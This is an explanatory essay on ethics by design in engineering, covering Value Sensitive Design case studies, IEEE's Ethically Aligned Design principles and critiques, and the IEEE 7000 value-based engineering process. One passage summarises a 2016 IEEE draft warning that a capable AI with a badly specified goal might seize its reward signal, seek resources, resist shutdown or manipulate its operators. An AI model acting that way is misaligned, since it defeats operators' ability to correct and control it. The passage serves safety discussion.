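# Ethics by design in engineering: Value Sensitive Design, Ethically Aligned Design and IEEE 7000

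## Value Sensitive Design: how values became part of design work

Ethics by design means dealing with ethical questions while engineers are still designing a system, instead of after people have begun to use it. Engineers make many of the choices that make a product helpful or harmful, such as what data it stores and what its default settings are, long before the public sees it, and changing them later is slow and expensive. The idea has taken several forms since the 1990s. Value Sensitive Design is a research method that began in the United States. *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019) is a book organised around eight principles, and IEEE 7000-2021 is a standard for turning values into system requirements. Both the book and the standard come from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional association that also publishes the standard behind Wi-Fi.

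A standard is a published document that sets out an agreed way of doing something. Most standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer's contract requires them. A product standard specifies properties of the finished product, such as the dimensions of a plug, which an inspector can measure. A process standard specifies the steps an organisation must take and record, but not what the finished product must be like. An inspector checks those steps by reading the organisation's records of whom it consulted, what it decided and why. Conformity means meeting a standard's requirements, as shown by evidence that others can check. Conformity to a process standard is therefore direct evidence of how an organisation worked, but only indirect evidence of what it made.

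Value Sensitive Design is looser than either kind of standard, since nobody certifies its use. Friedman and Hendry (2019), in *Value Sensitive Design*, trace it to a 1992 paper on human agency and responsible computing by Batya Friedman, a computer scientist, and Peter Kahn, a developmental psychologist. It got its name in 1996, when personal computers and the Web were spreading computing from universities and large firms to homes and schools. Philosophers had begun to analyse the ethics of computing, and Scandinavian designers had found ways to give workers a say in the systems they used. But those techniques were designed for the workplace, and Friedman and Kahn wanted a method for any technology and any value.

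*Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, defines a value broadly as whatever a person or group considers important in life, with examples ranging from friendship and clean air to morning tea. The 2019 book keeps this breadth but adds a focus on ethics and morality. The method rests on the claim that a design makes some values easier to realise and others harder, but does not determine how people will use it. For example, an office calendar that shows everyone's appointments in detail helps colleagues hold one another to account but makes privacy difficult, regardless of what its designers intended.

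### Three investigations

Value Sensitive Design involves three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, practitioners ask whom a system will affect and which values are at stake, and they define those values carefully enough to use them as criteria. In an empirical investigation, they use interviews, surveys, observation or experiments to learn how people understand the values and rank them when they conflict. In a technical investigation, they examine how an existing design helps or hinders a value, or build a new design to support it. A team may begin with any of the three.

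An early project on web browsers shows how each kind of work informs the others. Cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer, can track people without their knowledge. Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and their colleagues began with the concept of informed consent and drew five criteria for it from the literature on research ethics: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then used these criteria to examine how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had changed between 1995 and 1999. The browsers had improved, but in 1999 they still accepted every cookie by default and did not explain what harm or benefit a given cookie might bring.

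The team then added a sidebar to the Mozilla browser that listed each cookie as it arrived, in red if it came from a third party and in green otherwise. A click opened a tool for managing it. Trials with users showed that people who face constant requests for consent grow numb to them, or become so annoyed that they accept or refuse automatically. The five criteria had missed this problem, so the researchers added a sixth, minimal distraction, to their definition of informed consent and then changed the software to reflect it.

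### Whose values count

Value Sensitive Design distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, whom the system affects without their using it. Friedman and colleagues give the example of computerised medical records, which designers had often built around doctors, nurses, hospitals and insurers, with too little thought for patients. One person can hold both roles. A police officer who drives a car with a video camera is a direct stakeholder on duty, and an indirect one when a colleague's camera records her on an evening walk.

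Practitioners also distinguish three sets of values that are easily confused: those of the designers, those of the stakeholders, and those the project explicitly supports. The distinction mattered in UrbanSim, a computer simulation that predicts how a city will develop over twenty years or more under different policies. Its stakeholders disagreed deeply, with some caring about walkable neighbourhoods or open space and others about property rights or room for business to expand. Friedman and Hendry report that the designers themselves leaned towards environmental sustainability. If they had built that preference into the simulation, stakeholders with other priorities would have had reason to distrust the results. The designers instead committed the project to fairness, accountability and democracy, and let users choose the measures by which to judge each scenario. This commitment added technical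 work, because treating walking fairly alongside driving required a finer spatial grid than a model of car traffic needs.

### The plaza display

The case that best shows the value of considering people other than users began as a study of office comfort. Earlier research had found that patients recovered better from surgery when their window faced trees instead of a brick wall. Kahn, Friedman and their colleagues wondered whether a live picture of the outdoors could give people in windowless offices some of the same benefit. They put a high-definition camera on top of a university building, pointed it at a plaza with a fountain, and showed the view in real time on a large plasma screen inside.

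In the experiment, some participants worked beside a real window, some beside the same window with the screen covering it, and some beside a blank covering. The researchers recorded heart rate and, second by second, where each person looked. They also tested participants' thinking and creativity and interviewed each one for 50 minutes. According to the preliminary results, people looked at the screen as often as at the real window, and more often than at the blank covering. When they gazed for 30 seconds or longer, though, they recovered more from mild stress with the real window.

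All of this concerned the direct stakeholders, the people in the office. While working out whom else the display might affect, the team noticed that people crossing the plaza were appearing on a stranger's wall without knowing it. The team added two studies, reported in *The Watcher and the Watched* (Friedman, Kahn and colleagues, 2006). In the first, researchers surveyed 750 people walking through the plaza. In the second, they interviewed 120 people, asking many of the same questions of those watching and those on camera so that they could compare the answers directly. The *Coding Manual for "The Watcher and The Watched"* (Hagman, Severson and colleagues) describes four conditions, including 30 people in the office with the real window and 30 in the same office with the window covered.

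Kahn said in the University of Washington's *When it comes to privacy, gender matters* (2006) that 55% of those surveyed expressed some concern about having their image collected in a public place and displayed elsewhere. More women than men were concerned, whether the image would appear nearby or in Tokyo, and whether one person or millions would see it. Men in the plaza worried more than men looking at the screen, while women were equally concerned in both positions. The researchers interpreted these differences to mean that women feel more vulnerable, for example to stalking, and carry that concern into more of the roles they occupy.

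A study of office workers alone would have missed most of this. It would have recorded gains in comfort and perhaps creativity, and the men in its sample would have understated the concern felt by men in the plaza. The evidence is limited, however. It comes from one plaza at one American university, and Friedman and colleagues expected that concern about privacy in public might be quite different in another culture. People also said they were concerned, but they may not have been concerned enough to change their route to avoid a camera. The case produced advice for future designs, such as planning buildings with views of nature, whereas the browser project had produced working software.

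### Are stakeholders' values the right values?

In 2011 the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected that Value Sensitive Design gives no clear guidance on identifying stakeholders and leaves unclear how findings about people should bear on the analysis of concepts. Her most serious charge was that practitioners risk the naturalistic fallacy, inferring what is right from facts alone, here the facts about what people happen to value. If only 5% of the people in the plaza had minded the display, for example, no survey could settle whether it was acceptable. *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments* (Jacobs and Huldtgren, 2018) quotes her objection that the method cannot tell genuine moral values from "mere preferences, wishes, and whims".

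Defenders can point to a rule of thumb for choosing which stakeholders to consider. Since almost anyone may count as an indirect stakeholder, Friedman and colleagues tell designers to give priority to people whom the system affects strongly, and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, add that designers should give reasons both for including a group and for leaving one out, which lets others challenge the choice. Friedman and Hendry concede, however, that they know of no guaranteed way to list every stakeholder, and no principled way to decide when an indirect stakeholder's interests should outweigh a direct one's.

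The browser project is the best answer to the complaint about obscurity because it is easy to see how the finding changed the concept. Users grew numb to requests for consent, so informed consent needed another criterion. But philosophers had already worked on informed consent for decades, and the finding concerned how well a design served that accepted value, not whether the value was worth protecting.

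Friedman and her co-authors had themselves warned against the fallacy, writing that "is" does not imply "ought". Friedman and Hendry refuse on principle to choose one ethical theory for everyone. They reason that moral philosophers have argued for centuries without agreeing, and that designers cannot wait for the outcome. A project may still adopt a theory. Aimee van Wynsberghe used care ethics, which puts the relationship between carer and patient at the centre, to design healthcare robots, and Mary Cummings used just war theory for the controls of a missile system. Friedman and Hendry also argue that the method already nudges designers towards human well-being, dignity and justice, because it makes them consider harms to everyone affected. This is weaker than giving designers a reason to put those values first, since a team can carefully consider the harm to passers-by and still decide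 that the office workers' comfort matters more.

Jacobs and Huldtgren want practitioners to go further and commit openly to an ethical theory in every project. They consider grand principles, such as maximising overall welfare, too abstract to decide a particular case. They argue that comparison with settled cases also fails, because judging whether two cases are alike in the way that matters already requires a principle. They recommend mid-level theories, like those used in medical ethics, in which each of a few principles is binding unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger duty. Users then specify who must do what, where and when under each principle. People who disagree about the foundations of ethics can often agree at this level. Jacobs and Huldtgren write that a suitable theory should explain what morality is for, provide a basis for ranking values, and be simple enough for a team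 without an ethicist to use.

In the plaza, a team might begin with respect for autonomy and specify it as a duty not to show recognisable people to strangers without notice. That duty would count against the display whether 55% of passers-by objected or 5%. It would also suggest remedies, such as a sign or a blurred picture. The survey would still help show whom the camera troubles most, but the argument would no longer depend on it alone.

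The weak point is the choice of theory. Jacobs and Huldtgren leave it to practitioners, as the review *Ethics and Values in Design* observes, and they acknowledge that people weigh the same principles differently. A team that dislikes what one theory implies could look for another. Jacobs later narrowed the choice in *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies*, taking norms from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's account of what people must be able to do and be in order to live with dignity. But people still disagree about who should choose the capabilities. Nussbaum favours a fixed set, while the economist Amartya Sen would have each group select its own, and *Refining Value Sensitive Design* proposes a procedural version of the capability approach. Stating a theory is still better than leaving it unstated, because critics can challenge a stated principle and a team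 that abandons it halfway has to explain why. Manders-Huits is right that consultation cannot prove a value sound, but the replies offer a way to make the missing moral argument explicit.

### Use in AI projects

In *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, Cociancig and Heuer (2026) searched for work published between 2000 and 2024 and found 37 studies that applied Value Sensitive Design to AI without altering the method. Of these, 34 included conceptual work and 21 carried out all three investigations. Only one reported repeating any phase, although repetition allowed the browser team to correct its own concept. An earlier review of 17 projects outside AI found four that reported repetition. Some teams may have repeated steps without reporting it, but readers of the other 36 AI studies cannot tell whether later findings changed the designers' initial assumptions.

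The review also supports part of the older criticism. Authors rarely explained how they had identified stakeholders, and many described their technical work in vague phrases such as "technical analyses". The most common technical task was translating values into design requirements, but few studies followed a structured method for it. Two researchers noted that a value can usually be translated in more than one way. Fairness in a hiring system, for instance, could mean equal selection rates or equal error rates across groups, and engineers would build a different product depending on which they chose. Companies similarly complain that Value Sensitive Design gives them no fixed process to follow. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) lists uptake by industry among the problems still to solve.

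## Ethically Aligned Design: what the principles say and leave out

In Ethically Aligned Design, IEEE began with principles for all autonomous and intelligent systems, whereas researchers developed Value Sensitive Design one project at a time. IEEE's contributors use "autonomous and intelligent systems" instead of "AI", which they find vague. The term covers care robots and driverless cars as well as software such as chatbots.

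Committees of volunteers wrote IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* over about three years. The roboticist Alan Winfield co-chaired the committee on general principles. In a blog post also titled *Ethically Aligned Design*, Winfield (2016) described a demanding timetable, with most meetings held by phone. IEEE released a first draft in December 2016 and received over 200 pages of feedback. A second draft, with five new sections, followed in December 2017 and drew over 300 pages. Both drafts offered only "candidate recommendations", but IEEE dropped the word "candidate" in the first edition of 2019. By then, more than a thousand people had taken part.

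The book is guidance that the board of the IEEE Standards Association endorsed for governments, businesses and the public to consider. According to a disclaimer, it does not necessarily reflect IEEE's official position. Nobody can conform to it as they would to a standard, because it does not specify what evidence would show that a system had met a principle. Seven of the eight principles contain "shall", which marks a mandatory requirement in an IEEE standard. This wording can mislead, because companies are not required to follow the book.

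The contributors group their aims under three pillars:

- **Universal human values:** systems should respect human rights, increase well-being and serve everyone, not just one company or nation.
- **Political self-determination and data agency:** people should control the data that make up their digital identity, so that the technology supports political freedom.
- **Technical dependability:** systems should reliably do what their designers intended, and others should be able to check that they do.

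The eight principles turn these aims into duties, mostly for creators, who design and manufacture systems, and operators, who run them. Each principle comes with more specific recommendations.

| Principle | What it asks | One of its recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Respect, promote and protect internationally recognised rights | Keep systems subordinate to human judgement and control |
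| Well-being | Treat increased well-being as a primary measure of success | Use accepted measures of well-being, not only profit or economic growth |
| Data agency | Let people access their data and share them securely | Give people a software agent that decides who may process their data, and why |
| Effectiveness | Provide evidence that a system works and suits its purpose | Publish results for a single vehicle and for the whole fleet |
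| Transparency | Make the basis of a decision always discoverable | Fit care robots with a button that makes them explain their last action |
| Accountability | Provide an unambiguous rationale for all decisions | Keep a register that shows who is legally responsible |
| Awareness of misuse | Guard against all potential misuses and risks | Design systems to minimise opportunities for misuse |
| Competence | Specify the skills that safe operation requires, and stick to them | Limit what novice operators can do |

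### Three principles and a large neural network

Suppose a bank uses a large neural network to decide on loans. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers in the network until its outputs fit a set of examples, without engineers writing the rules it follows. Each later decision comes from arithmetic on a great many of those numbers at once.

Under the transparency principle, the basis of a decision should "always be discoverable". The bank can store the application and the version of the network that assessed it, and engineers can then recalculate every step that led to a refusal. But IEEE defines transparency as being able to discover how and why a system made a decision, and an applicant cannot learn from a list of several billion multiplications whether her income or her postcode counted against her. Engineers can change the postcode and see whether the answer changes, which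 gives useful but partial evidence. If the network can write, the bank can also ask it for reasons, but the reply is another output and may not describe the calculation behind the refusal. Ethically Aligned Design acknowledges that some tasks may defy simple explanation and recommends standards with measurable levels of transparency, some of which the bank's network could reach.

The accountability principle in Ethically Aligned Design calls for "an unambiguous rationale for all decisions made", although the book's longer discussion of the principle omits "all". An unambiguous rationale is hard to give when a bank uses a large neural network to refuse a loan, because two methods of explaining the same refusal can give different answers. The bank could comply by using the network only to read documents and deciding by a written rule about income and debt. Read literally, the principle would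 therefore keep large networks out of many decisions. Some people would welcome that, but the recommendations do not go that far. They call for records of a system's intended use, training data and goals, and of who is legally responsible for it. The bank can supply all of these, and they would help a court decide whom to hold liable even if nobody could explain the refusal.

The duty to guard against "all potential misuses" is hardest to meet for a general-purpose model, an AI model built for many uses that its developer does not know in advance. Someone who asks such a model how a software flaw works may want to repair it or exploit it. Ethically Aligned Design gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up offensive language from users who set out to corrupt it. It recommends that creators know the methods of misuse and reduce the opportunities, which is less than the principle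 requires. In a later chapter, under the heading "Failures will occur", contributors accept that nobody can predict every risk and recommend fail-safe components and a public database of harmful outcomes.

A large network would fail all three of these principles however careful its developer was, so they cannot separate good work from bad. They could be defended as ideals, and IEEE does describe the book as partly aspirational. The recommendations are more useful for judging work, because a developer can carry them out and an outsider can check whether she did.

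### Starting from a community's norms

Ethically Aligned Design has a chapter on building values into the machine itself. It questions whether engineers can program a value such as fairness directly, because the concept of a value is still too unsettled. It favours working with norms, which people show in their behaviour and which engineers can write as instructions for a particular setting. Even a simple norm needs some interpretation. For example, if a robot must not stand too close to people, engineers have to specify a minimum distance.

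Developers first identify the norms of the specific community where the system will work, such as a nursing home. IEEE recommends empirical research for this, including research with vulnerable groups whose norms may differ from those of the majority. Developers then build the norms into the system and test whether it follows them. They repeat this work throughout the system's life, because norms change and the first round of research will have missed some.

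Engineers can write the norms as explicit rules, but a system limited to fixed rules cannot adapt to new situations. They can instead train a system on examples of acceptable behaviour, but this makes it harder to control what the system learns. In a hybrid design, a learned component proposes an action and a rule-based "gateway" checks it before the system acts. To check that a system follows the norms, evaluators can use a mathematical proof, which can cover every case but requires access to the system's decision-making. For a machine learning system, they may have to rely on sample scenarios, including some designed to make it break a norm, and IEEE tells them to state their conclusions with less confidence when they do.

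Manders-Huits's objection to Value Sensitive Design also applies to Ethically Aligned Design, since a community may accept things that are wrong. Ethically Aligned Design answers the objection more firmly than Friedman and Hendry do, by requiring that the norms engineers use respect universal human rights. If a user wants a system to insult a social group, the community's norm against insults prevails. If the community itself is racist, Ethically Aligned Design in some cases favors trying to persuade it to accept a system that follows international law or broader humanitarian principles.

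It is less clear which community should count. Researchers can interview the residents, staff and families of a nursing home, but a general-purpose model may serve people in a hundred countries at once, and Ethically Aligned Design calls a universal set of norms unrealistic.

### The missing chapters

The first edition lacks three chapters that committees had been preparing on autonomous weapons, extended reality (virtual and augmented reality), and the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence (AI with broad abilities that match or exceed those of humans). In the acknowledgements, IEEE says it left them out "for timing reasons".

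The first draft of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) contains a chapter on artificial general intelligence. The chapter's committee warned that a system with a badly specified goal becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Such a system might take control of its reward signal, or seek resources and resist being switched off because both would help with almost any goal. The committee recommended that developers work on tools for understanding a system's reasoning, secure environments for testing it, and ways to ensure that it lets its operators correct it or shut it down.

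The committee also argued that developers cannot easily add safety later. It compared AI with the programming language C, whose designers chose a compact way of storing text that still exposes software to attack decades afterwards. It wanted systems to be "safe by design". A system with a strong incentive to manipulate its operators would not qualify, even if restrictions stopped it, because restrictions should only be a backup. It also called for review boards of impartial experts, with special reviews if a system greatly exceeded expectations or began improving itself rapidly. It wanted researchers who thought their laboratory was falling behind on safety to be able to tell the wider research community without fear of retaliation.

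The weapons committee recommended that weapons systems be under meaningful human control and have audit trails that show who was responsible. It warned that autonomous weapons are well suited to covert use and could make conflicts escalate quickly.

The first edition keeps parts of this advice, including the demand for human control and the recommendation to use fail-safe components. But the 2016 chapter on general intelligence directly addressed developers of powerful general systems, and its advice on incentives, review boards and staff warnings fits today's large models better than much of what IEEE kept. IEEE said in 2019 that the missing chapters could appear in a later edition or elsewhere. It is unclear whether IEEE ever published a final version of either chapter.

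IEEE expected to publish future editions of the book, but there does not seem to have been a second. IEEE did start a series of papers called Ethically Aligned Design for Business, and in 2023 the initiative's executive committee agreed on a successor programme. That programme's planned report, "Beyond Risk Framing in AI Governance", extends "Safety by Design" to generative AI.

### Can principles change what developers do?

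By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI. Many of these principles resembled those of medical ethics, which doctors had used for decades with some success. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that the resemblance was misleading because AI development lacked four things that made principles work in medicine.

1. **A common aim.** Doctors and patients both want the patient to get well, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the patient's interest. AI companies owe that duty mainly to their shareholders, and the people their systems affect may want something quite different. Hospitals face commercial pressure too, but Mittelstadt replied that strict regulation stops them from putting money before patients.
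2. **A professional history.** Medicine learned from its failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and American rules on research followed the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many fields and have no comparable account of what a good developer does.
3. **Proven methods.** Hospitals have ethics committees and tested policies that turn principles into daily practice. In AI, people can agree on "fairness" and still disagree about every requirement that follows from it, so each step needs its own justification. Mittelstadt noted that researchers had mostly tried Value Sensitive Design and similar methods in universities, which are more receptive to ethical questions than companies.
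4. **Accountability.** A negligent doctor can face a lawsuit and lose her licence. IEEE can expel a member, but in most places a software engineer needs no licence and can carry on working.

The last point matters most for Ethically Aligned Design because following it is voluntary. Mittelstadt cited a meta-analysis which found that merely having an ethical code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

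He also cited an experiment by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, which tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body for computing. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professionals with at least five years' experience, and asked them to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told 90 participants, chosen at random, that the company had strong ethical standards. They told the other 78 that its culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version of it. All participants then chose one of two actions or "unsure" for each of 11 dilemmas, most of them based on posts in an online forum for developers.

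The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any dilemma, for students or professionals. In one case, about taking company data home to continue working, nearly all the students made the same choice whether or not they had seen the code, so the code could not have improved many answers. Other dilemmas divided people more evenly. On collecting user data, 8 of the 29 students who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 15 of the 34 who did not. That gap could be chance, or a real effect that the sample was too small to confirm.

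News stories may have had more influence. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only during emissions tests. None of the 19 students who recognised the story said they would write such software, and students who did not mention it were significantly more willing to. But the researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

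The study measured what people said they would do after one brief exposure to a code, without training or any penalty for breaking it. It is good evidence that a list of principles alone is unlikely to change developers' behaviour much. Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018) that keeping a code up to date was still admirable, but that the profession needed to find out what does promote ethical behaviour.

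### What the book led to

By 2019, IEEE counted fourteen standards projects inspired by the work on *Ethically Aligned Design*, covering subjects such as algorithmic bias, children's data and fail-safe design. According to IEEE's own list, a committee of the initiative inspired eight of them. The best known became IEEE 7000. Another took up the recommendation for measurable levels of transparency, which shows how a principle nobody could meet in full can lead to something engineers can test. IEEE also launched a certification programme, a forerunner of its CertifAIEd scheme.

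According to IEEE, the European Commission's expert group on AI named the book as a major source of inspiration in its draft ethics guidelines. This matters for Mittelstadt's argument because he accepted that principles would have succeeded if they led to regulation with clear duties towards users. Guidelines can influence the people who write regulation, though they are not regulation themselves.

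These results partly answer Mittelstadt's third objection, since standards are a way to turn principles into requirements. He himself said that such initiatives rarely offer technical definitions, and named *Ethically Aligned Design* as an exception. He added that its effect on commercial work remained to be seen. The number of standards projects does not show that effect, because a standard can change a product only if a company adopts it.

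## IEEE 7000: from a value to a system requirement

IEEE 7000-2021 is the best known of the standards that grew out of *Ethically Aligned Design*, but its method owes more to Value Sensitive Design. The working group began in 2016 with a textbook by Sarah Spiekermann, an information systems professor in Vienna and the group's vice-chair. According to *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann, 2021), 154 experts took part at some point. In 2021, 77 people voted on the text and 93% approved it. IEEE published the standard that September, and ISO and IEC adopted it in 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022.

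The group wanted each project team to discover the relevant values instead of starting from a list of principles. It also decided that the standard should not be mainly about "better AI". According to the scope statement in the international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness and privacy. A bank could use it to decide what fairness should mean for its loan software, but its engineers would need another source for the mathematics. The standard is voluntary, and following it does not by itself ensure that a company complies with the law, although European Commission researchers have examined how it might support AI regulation.

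### The organisation and the Value Lead

The introduction to the standard lists five policies that make it easier to use:

- the organisation is ready to involve a wide group of stakeholders in engineering
- its projects have an open, transparent and inclusive culture
- it is committed to quality
- its top leaders are dedicated to ethical values
- it sets aside enough time and money to define ethical requirements.

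*Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) presents these as conditions an organisation must meet. The standard's own wording is softer, and the list appears in its introduction, which is not formally part of the standard. An auditor therefore has no reason to fail a company for being secretive based on the list alone.

A specialist called the Value Lead guides the work. She needs to know moral philosophy, the details of widely accepted values such as privacy, and enough engineering to see how a system could support them. She helps engineers, managers and stakeholders work together, but the whole team shares responsibility for ethics. She also has to stop the team from simply adopting an existing list of values.

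### What older customers wanted from a shop app

Spiekermann and Winkler illustrate the danger of such lists with a system for tracking customers' location inside a fashion shop, which the retailer was aiming at older people. One group of students in Vienna read a list of principles that included privacy and identified privacy as the most important ethical challenge. Another group read no list, but visited the shop and talked to older customers. These students concluded that the most important value the system could offer was helpfulness, because staff could come to a customer who needed them. Privacy became secondary for the customers once they got help in return for their location.

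Spiekermann and Winkler argue that the list had primed the first group. That is plausible, but the second group had also visited the shop, and the visit alone could explain the difference. Spiekermann and Winkler also do not report how many customers the students spoke to. The example is better evidence for talking to the people concerned than for avoiding lists. It also shows a risk of relying on those conversations, since a retailer could use the customers' answers as an excuse to neglect their privacy.

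### From answers to core values

The team first describes the system and the setting where people will use it. For the shop app, this would include the customers, the staff, the data the app collects and any outside company that stores that data. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020), in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, recommend analysing at least the immediate partners too, because a careless storage company could expose customers' movements even if the retailer was careful. Some technologies, such as image recognition, have too many possible uses to describe. For these, they recommend starting the analysis early, and no later than when someone trains the system for a known industry or applies it there.

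The team and a broad group of stakeholders then answer three questions, each drawn from a tradition in moral philosophy:

1. **Utilitarianism**, which judges actions by their consequences: what values would the system affect, for better or worse, if people used it on a large scale?
2. **Virtue ethics**, which is about good character: how would the system affect people's character in the long term?
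3. **Duty ethics**, which is about principles that bind us whatever the consequences: which of the team's own principles would the system affect, and which are important enough to preserve in society?

For the shop app, the team might answer the first question with faster service, the second with the concern that customers could become impatient with staff, and the third with the principle that nobody should be tracked without knowing it. If the local culture has a different ethical tradition, the standard encourages the team to add a fourth question from it.

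These questions partly provide the commitment to ethical theory that Jacobs and Huldtgren wanted from Value Sensitive Design. But the theories are there to help people think of values, and do not determine which value should take priority. A utilitarian and a follower of Kant could answer all three questions and still disagree about whether the shop should track anyone.

Next, the Value Lead groups the answers into core values and their value qualities. A core value is central to this system in its context, such as helpfulness. A value quality is a concrete way the system could realise or undermine that value. For helpfulness, the qualities include quick access to staff, finding one's way around the shop and saving time. One way to find the core values is to count how often people mention each value. Spiekermann and Winkler warn that counting can hide an essential value that few people mention,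 so the Value Lead should use her own judgement and then check the result with stakeholders.

People rarely think of every quality of a value. A customer who objects to the shop selling her data may not think to ask for a copy that she can take elsewhere, which the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers under "data portability". The team therefore draws on law and philosophy to add the missing qualities to each core value, much as in a conceptual investigation in Value Sensitive Design. It consults these sources after listening to people, so that the sources add to what people said without determining it.

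### How the ranking can restore privacy

Company leaders and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values, which determines the priorities for development. They consider seven criteria:

1. Stakeholders agree that the system is good for society and causes no unnecessary harm.
2. The organisation does not treat people only as tools for its own purposes.
3. Its leaders can take responsibility for the ranking under their own moral principles.
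4. It keeps to any ethical principles it has already stated.
5. It can make the ranking part of its business mission.
6. It protects the environment as much as possible.
7. It takes account of existing ethical guidelines.

In the shop, the customers' answers would put helpfulness first. Under the last criterion, the team returns to the outside sources it set aside at the start, which Spiekermann and Winkler say include laws and human rights agreements. Because these protect privacy, they write that privacy "might be ranked before helpfulness", or at least high enough for the app to comply with the law. The second criterion could also support privacy, since they say in their 2020 article that a service created mainly to profit from selling customers' data uses those customers as mere means.

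But the criteria have no fixed weights, so two retailers could apply them to the same app and produce different rankings. In Europe, the GDPR would bind both retailers regardless of the ranking. The ranking matters more where the law is weak, and there it depends heavily on the consciences of the people who do the ranking. Spiekermann and Winkler try to put some pressure on those people by asking executives to endorse the priorities publicly, get the consent of stakeholder representatives, and consider not building the system at all.

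### A requirement that someone can test

For each quality of a core value, the team writes one or more ethical value requirements, which are technical or organisational conditions that must hold for the system to respect the value. Informed consent, for example, is one quality of privacy. Spiekermann and Winkler suggest requiring that users can consent easily, with instantly available information that a layperson can understand.

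"Easily" and "understand" are still open to interpretation, so the team should add testable thresholds where it can. The retailer could require that the explanation opens within one second, and that after a trial nine out of ten customers over 70 can say what the shop records and how to stop it. But a company that sets its own thresholds can set them low, which is why the 2020 article recommends agreeing on minimum levels with stakeholders.

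Some requirements need no software. A button that summons staff is useless if nobody is free to come, so the retailer has to employ enough people. For each technical requirement, the team identifies threats, which are things that could prevent the system from meeting it, and chooses a measure, called a control, to deal with each threat. The table follows two values through the process, with illustrative threats and controls.

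| Core value | Value quality | Ethical value requirement | Threat | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Quick access to staff | Enough staff answer calls from the app | Too many customers call at once | Managers add staff at busy times |
| Privacy | Informed consent | Customers can consent easily and understand what they are agreeing to | Customers tap "agree" without reading | Tracking stays off until a customer presses the help button |

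Teams need a more thorough analysis if a failure could seriously harm someone's health or security, or if a regulator demands an impact assessment. In it, they examine how likely each threat is and how much damage it could do, choose stronger controls where necessary, and record the risk that remains. Spiekermann and Winkler admit that many threats to human values are hard to quantify, and in those cases they consider it enough to judge whether a threat is realistic.

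The team records every step in a Value Register and numbers the entries so that others can trace them. An auditor who asks why tracking is off by default can follow the numbers back from the control to informed consent and privacy. The 2020 article recommends that the register also include stakeholders' disagreements and the signatures of the executives who approved the priorities. After launch, the team monitors whether the controls work and adds any values it missed.

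Spiekermann and Winkler describe the register as "objective proof" that engineers intended to do good. It is better evidence than a promise, and it would help investigators find out who made a bad decision. But a retailer could keep a perfect register for an app that customers find confusing. Spiekermann and Winkler acknowledge that it is hard to prove a finished system has achieved its values, partly because people perceive values differently, and they recommend collecting people's experiences of the system.

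### What the Vienna trials measured

Spiekermann and Winkler claim that stakeholders in three case studies named 16 to 19 values each on average, and that the method detects ten times more harms than ordinary development does. Both claims come from an early version of a study that Bednar and Spiekermann later published as *The Power of Ethics* (2023).

The participants were 71 master's students in information systems. Twelve worked on an app for bicycle couriers, 24 on a fictitious smart teddy bear, and 35, in 18 teams, on a telemedicine system that a real start-up was planning. After about six hours of lectures on innovation, they drew up a product roadmap, a plan of the features a company wants to add over time. They based it on new technology, competitors and what users seemed to need. Several weeks later, after six hours of teaching on the three ethical theories, they analysed the same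 product again, using each theory in turn.

On average, the roadmaps contained about five ideas related to values, and the ethical analyses added about 18 new ones. The averages for the three products ranged from 16 to 19, which matches the first claim, except that the "stakeholders" were students or teams of students. The roadmaps listed no adverse effects and the ethical analyses listed an average of ten, so "ten times" is not a true ratio.

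The instructions probably explain much of this gap. Only the ethical task explicitly asked students to list harms. Every student also did the roadmap task first, and so knew the product better by the second task. Bednar and Spiekermann tried to correct for the fixed order by counting a repeated idea only the first time it appeared, which favoured the roadmap. But they had no group that listed possible harms without learning any ethical theory, so the study cannot show how much the theories contributed.

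There is some evidence that the theories prompt different ideas. Participants identified 47 virtues across the three products, 44 of them in answer to the virtue ethics question. They asked, for example, whether patients who could always reach a doctor online would become impatient. Utilitarianism produced the most ideas, about nine per participant or team, and duty ethics the fewest, two to three. None of the theories prompted much thought about the environment. The only environmental value participants found was a greener city, thanks to bicycle deliveries.

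The study counted people's ideas but did not measure harm from finished products, and a team might list harms without preventing any of them. The researchers also had a stake in the outcome, since Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard and had helped develop the method. Bednar and Spiekermann describe the use of students as a potential weakness. These limitations do not make the results wrong, but a study by independent researchers with working engineers would be more convincing.

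### The telemedicine start-up and the cost of starting late

The telemedicine case went beyond classroom work. The start-up wanted patients to speak by video to a general practitioner, who would refer them to a specialist whom other doctors had rated highly. Its business plan mentioned 12 values, such as efficiency and convenience. Spiekermann and Winkler report that students found 54 unique ways the platform could violate values and 63 positive values it could promote. Their 2020 article gives much higher totals of 214 negative and 253 positive effects, which may include repeats. The researchers took several days to sort these into 14 core values.

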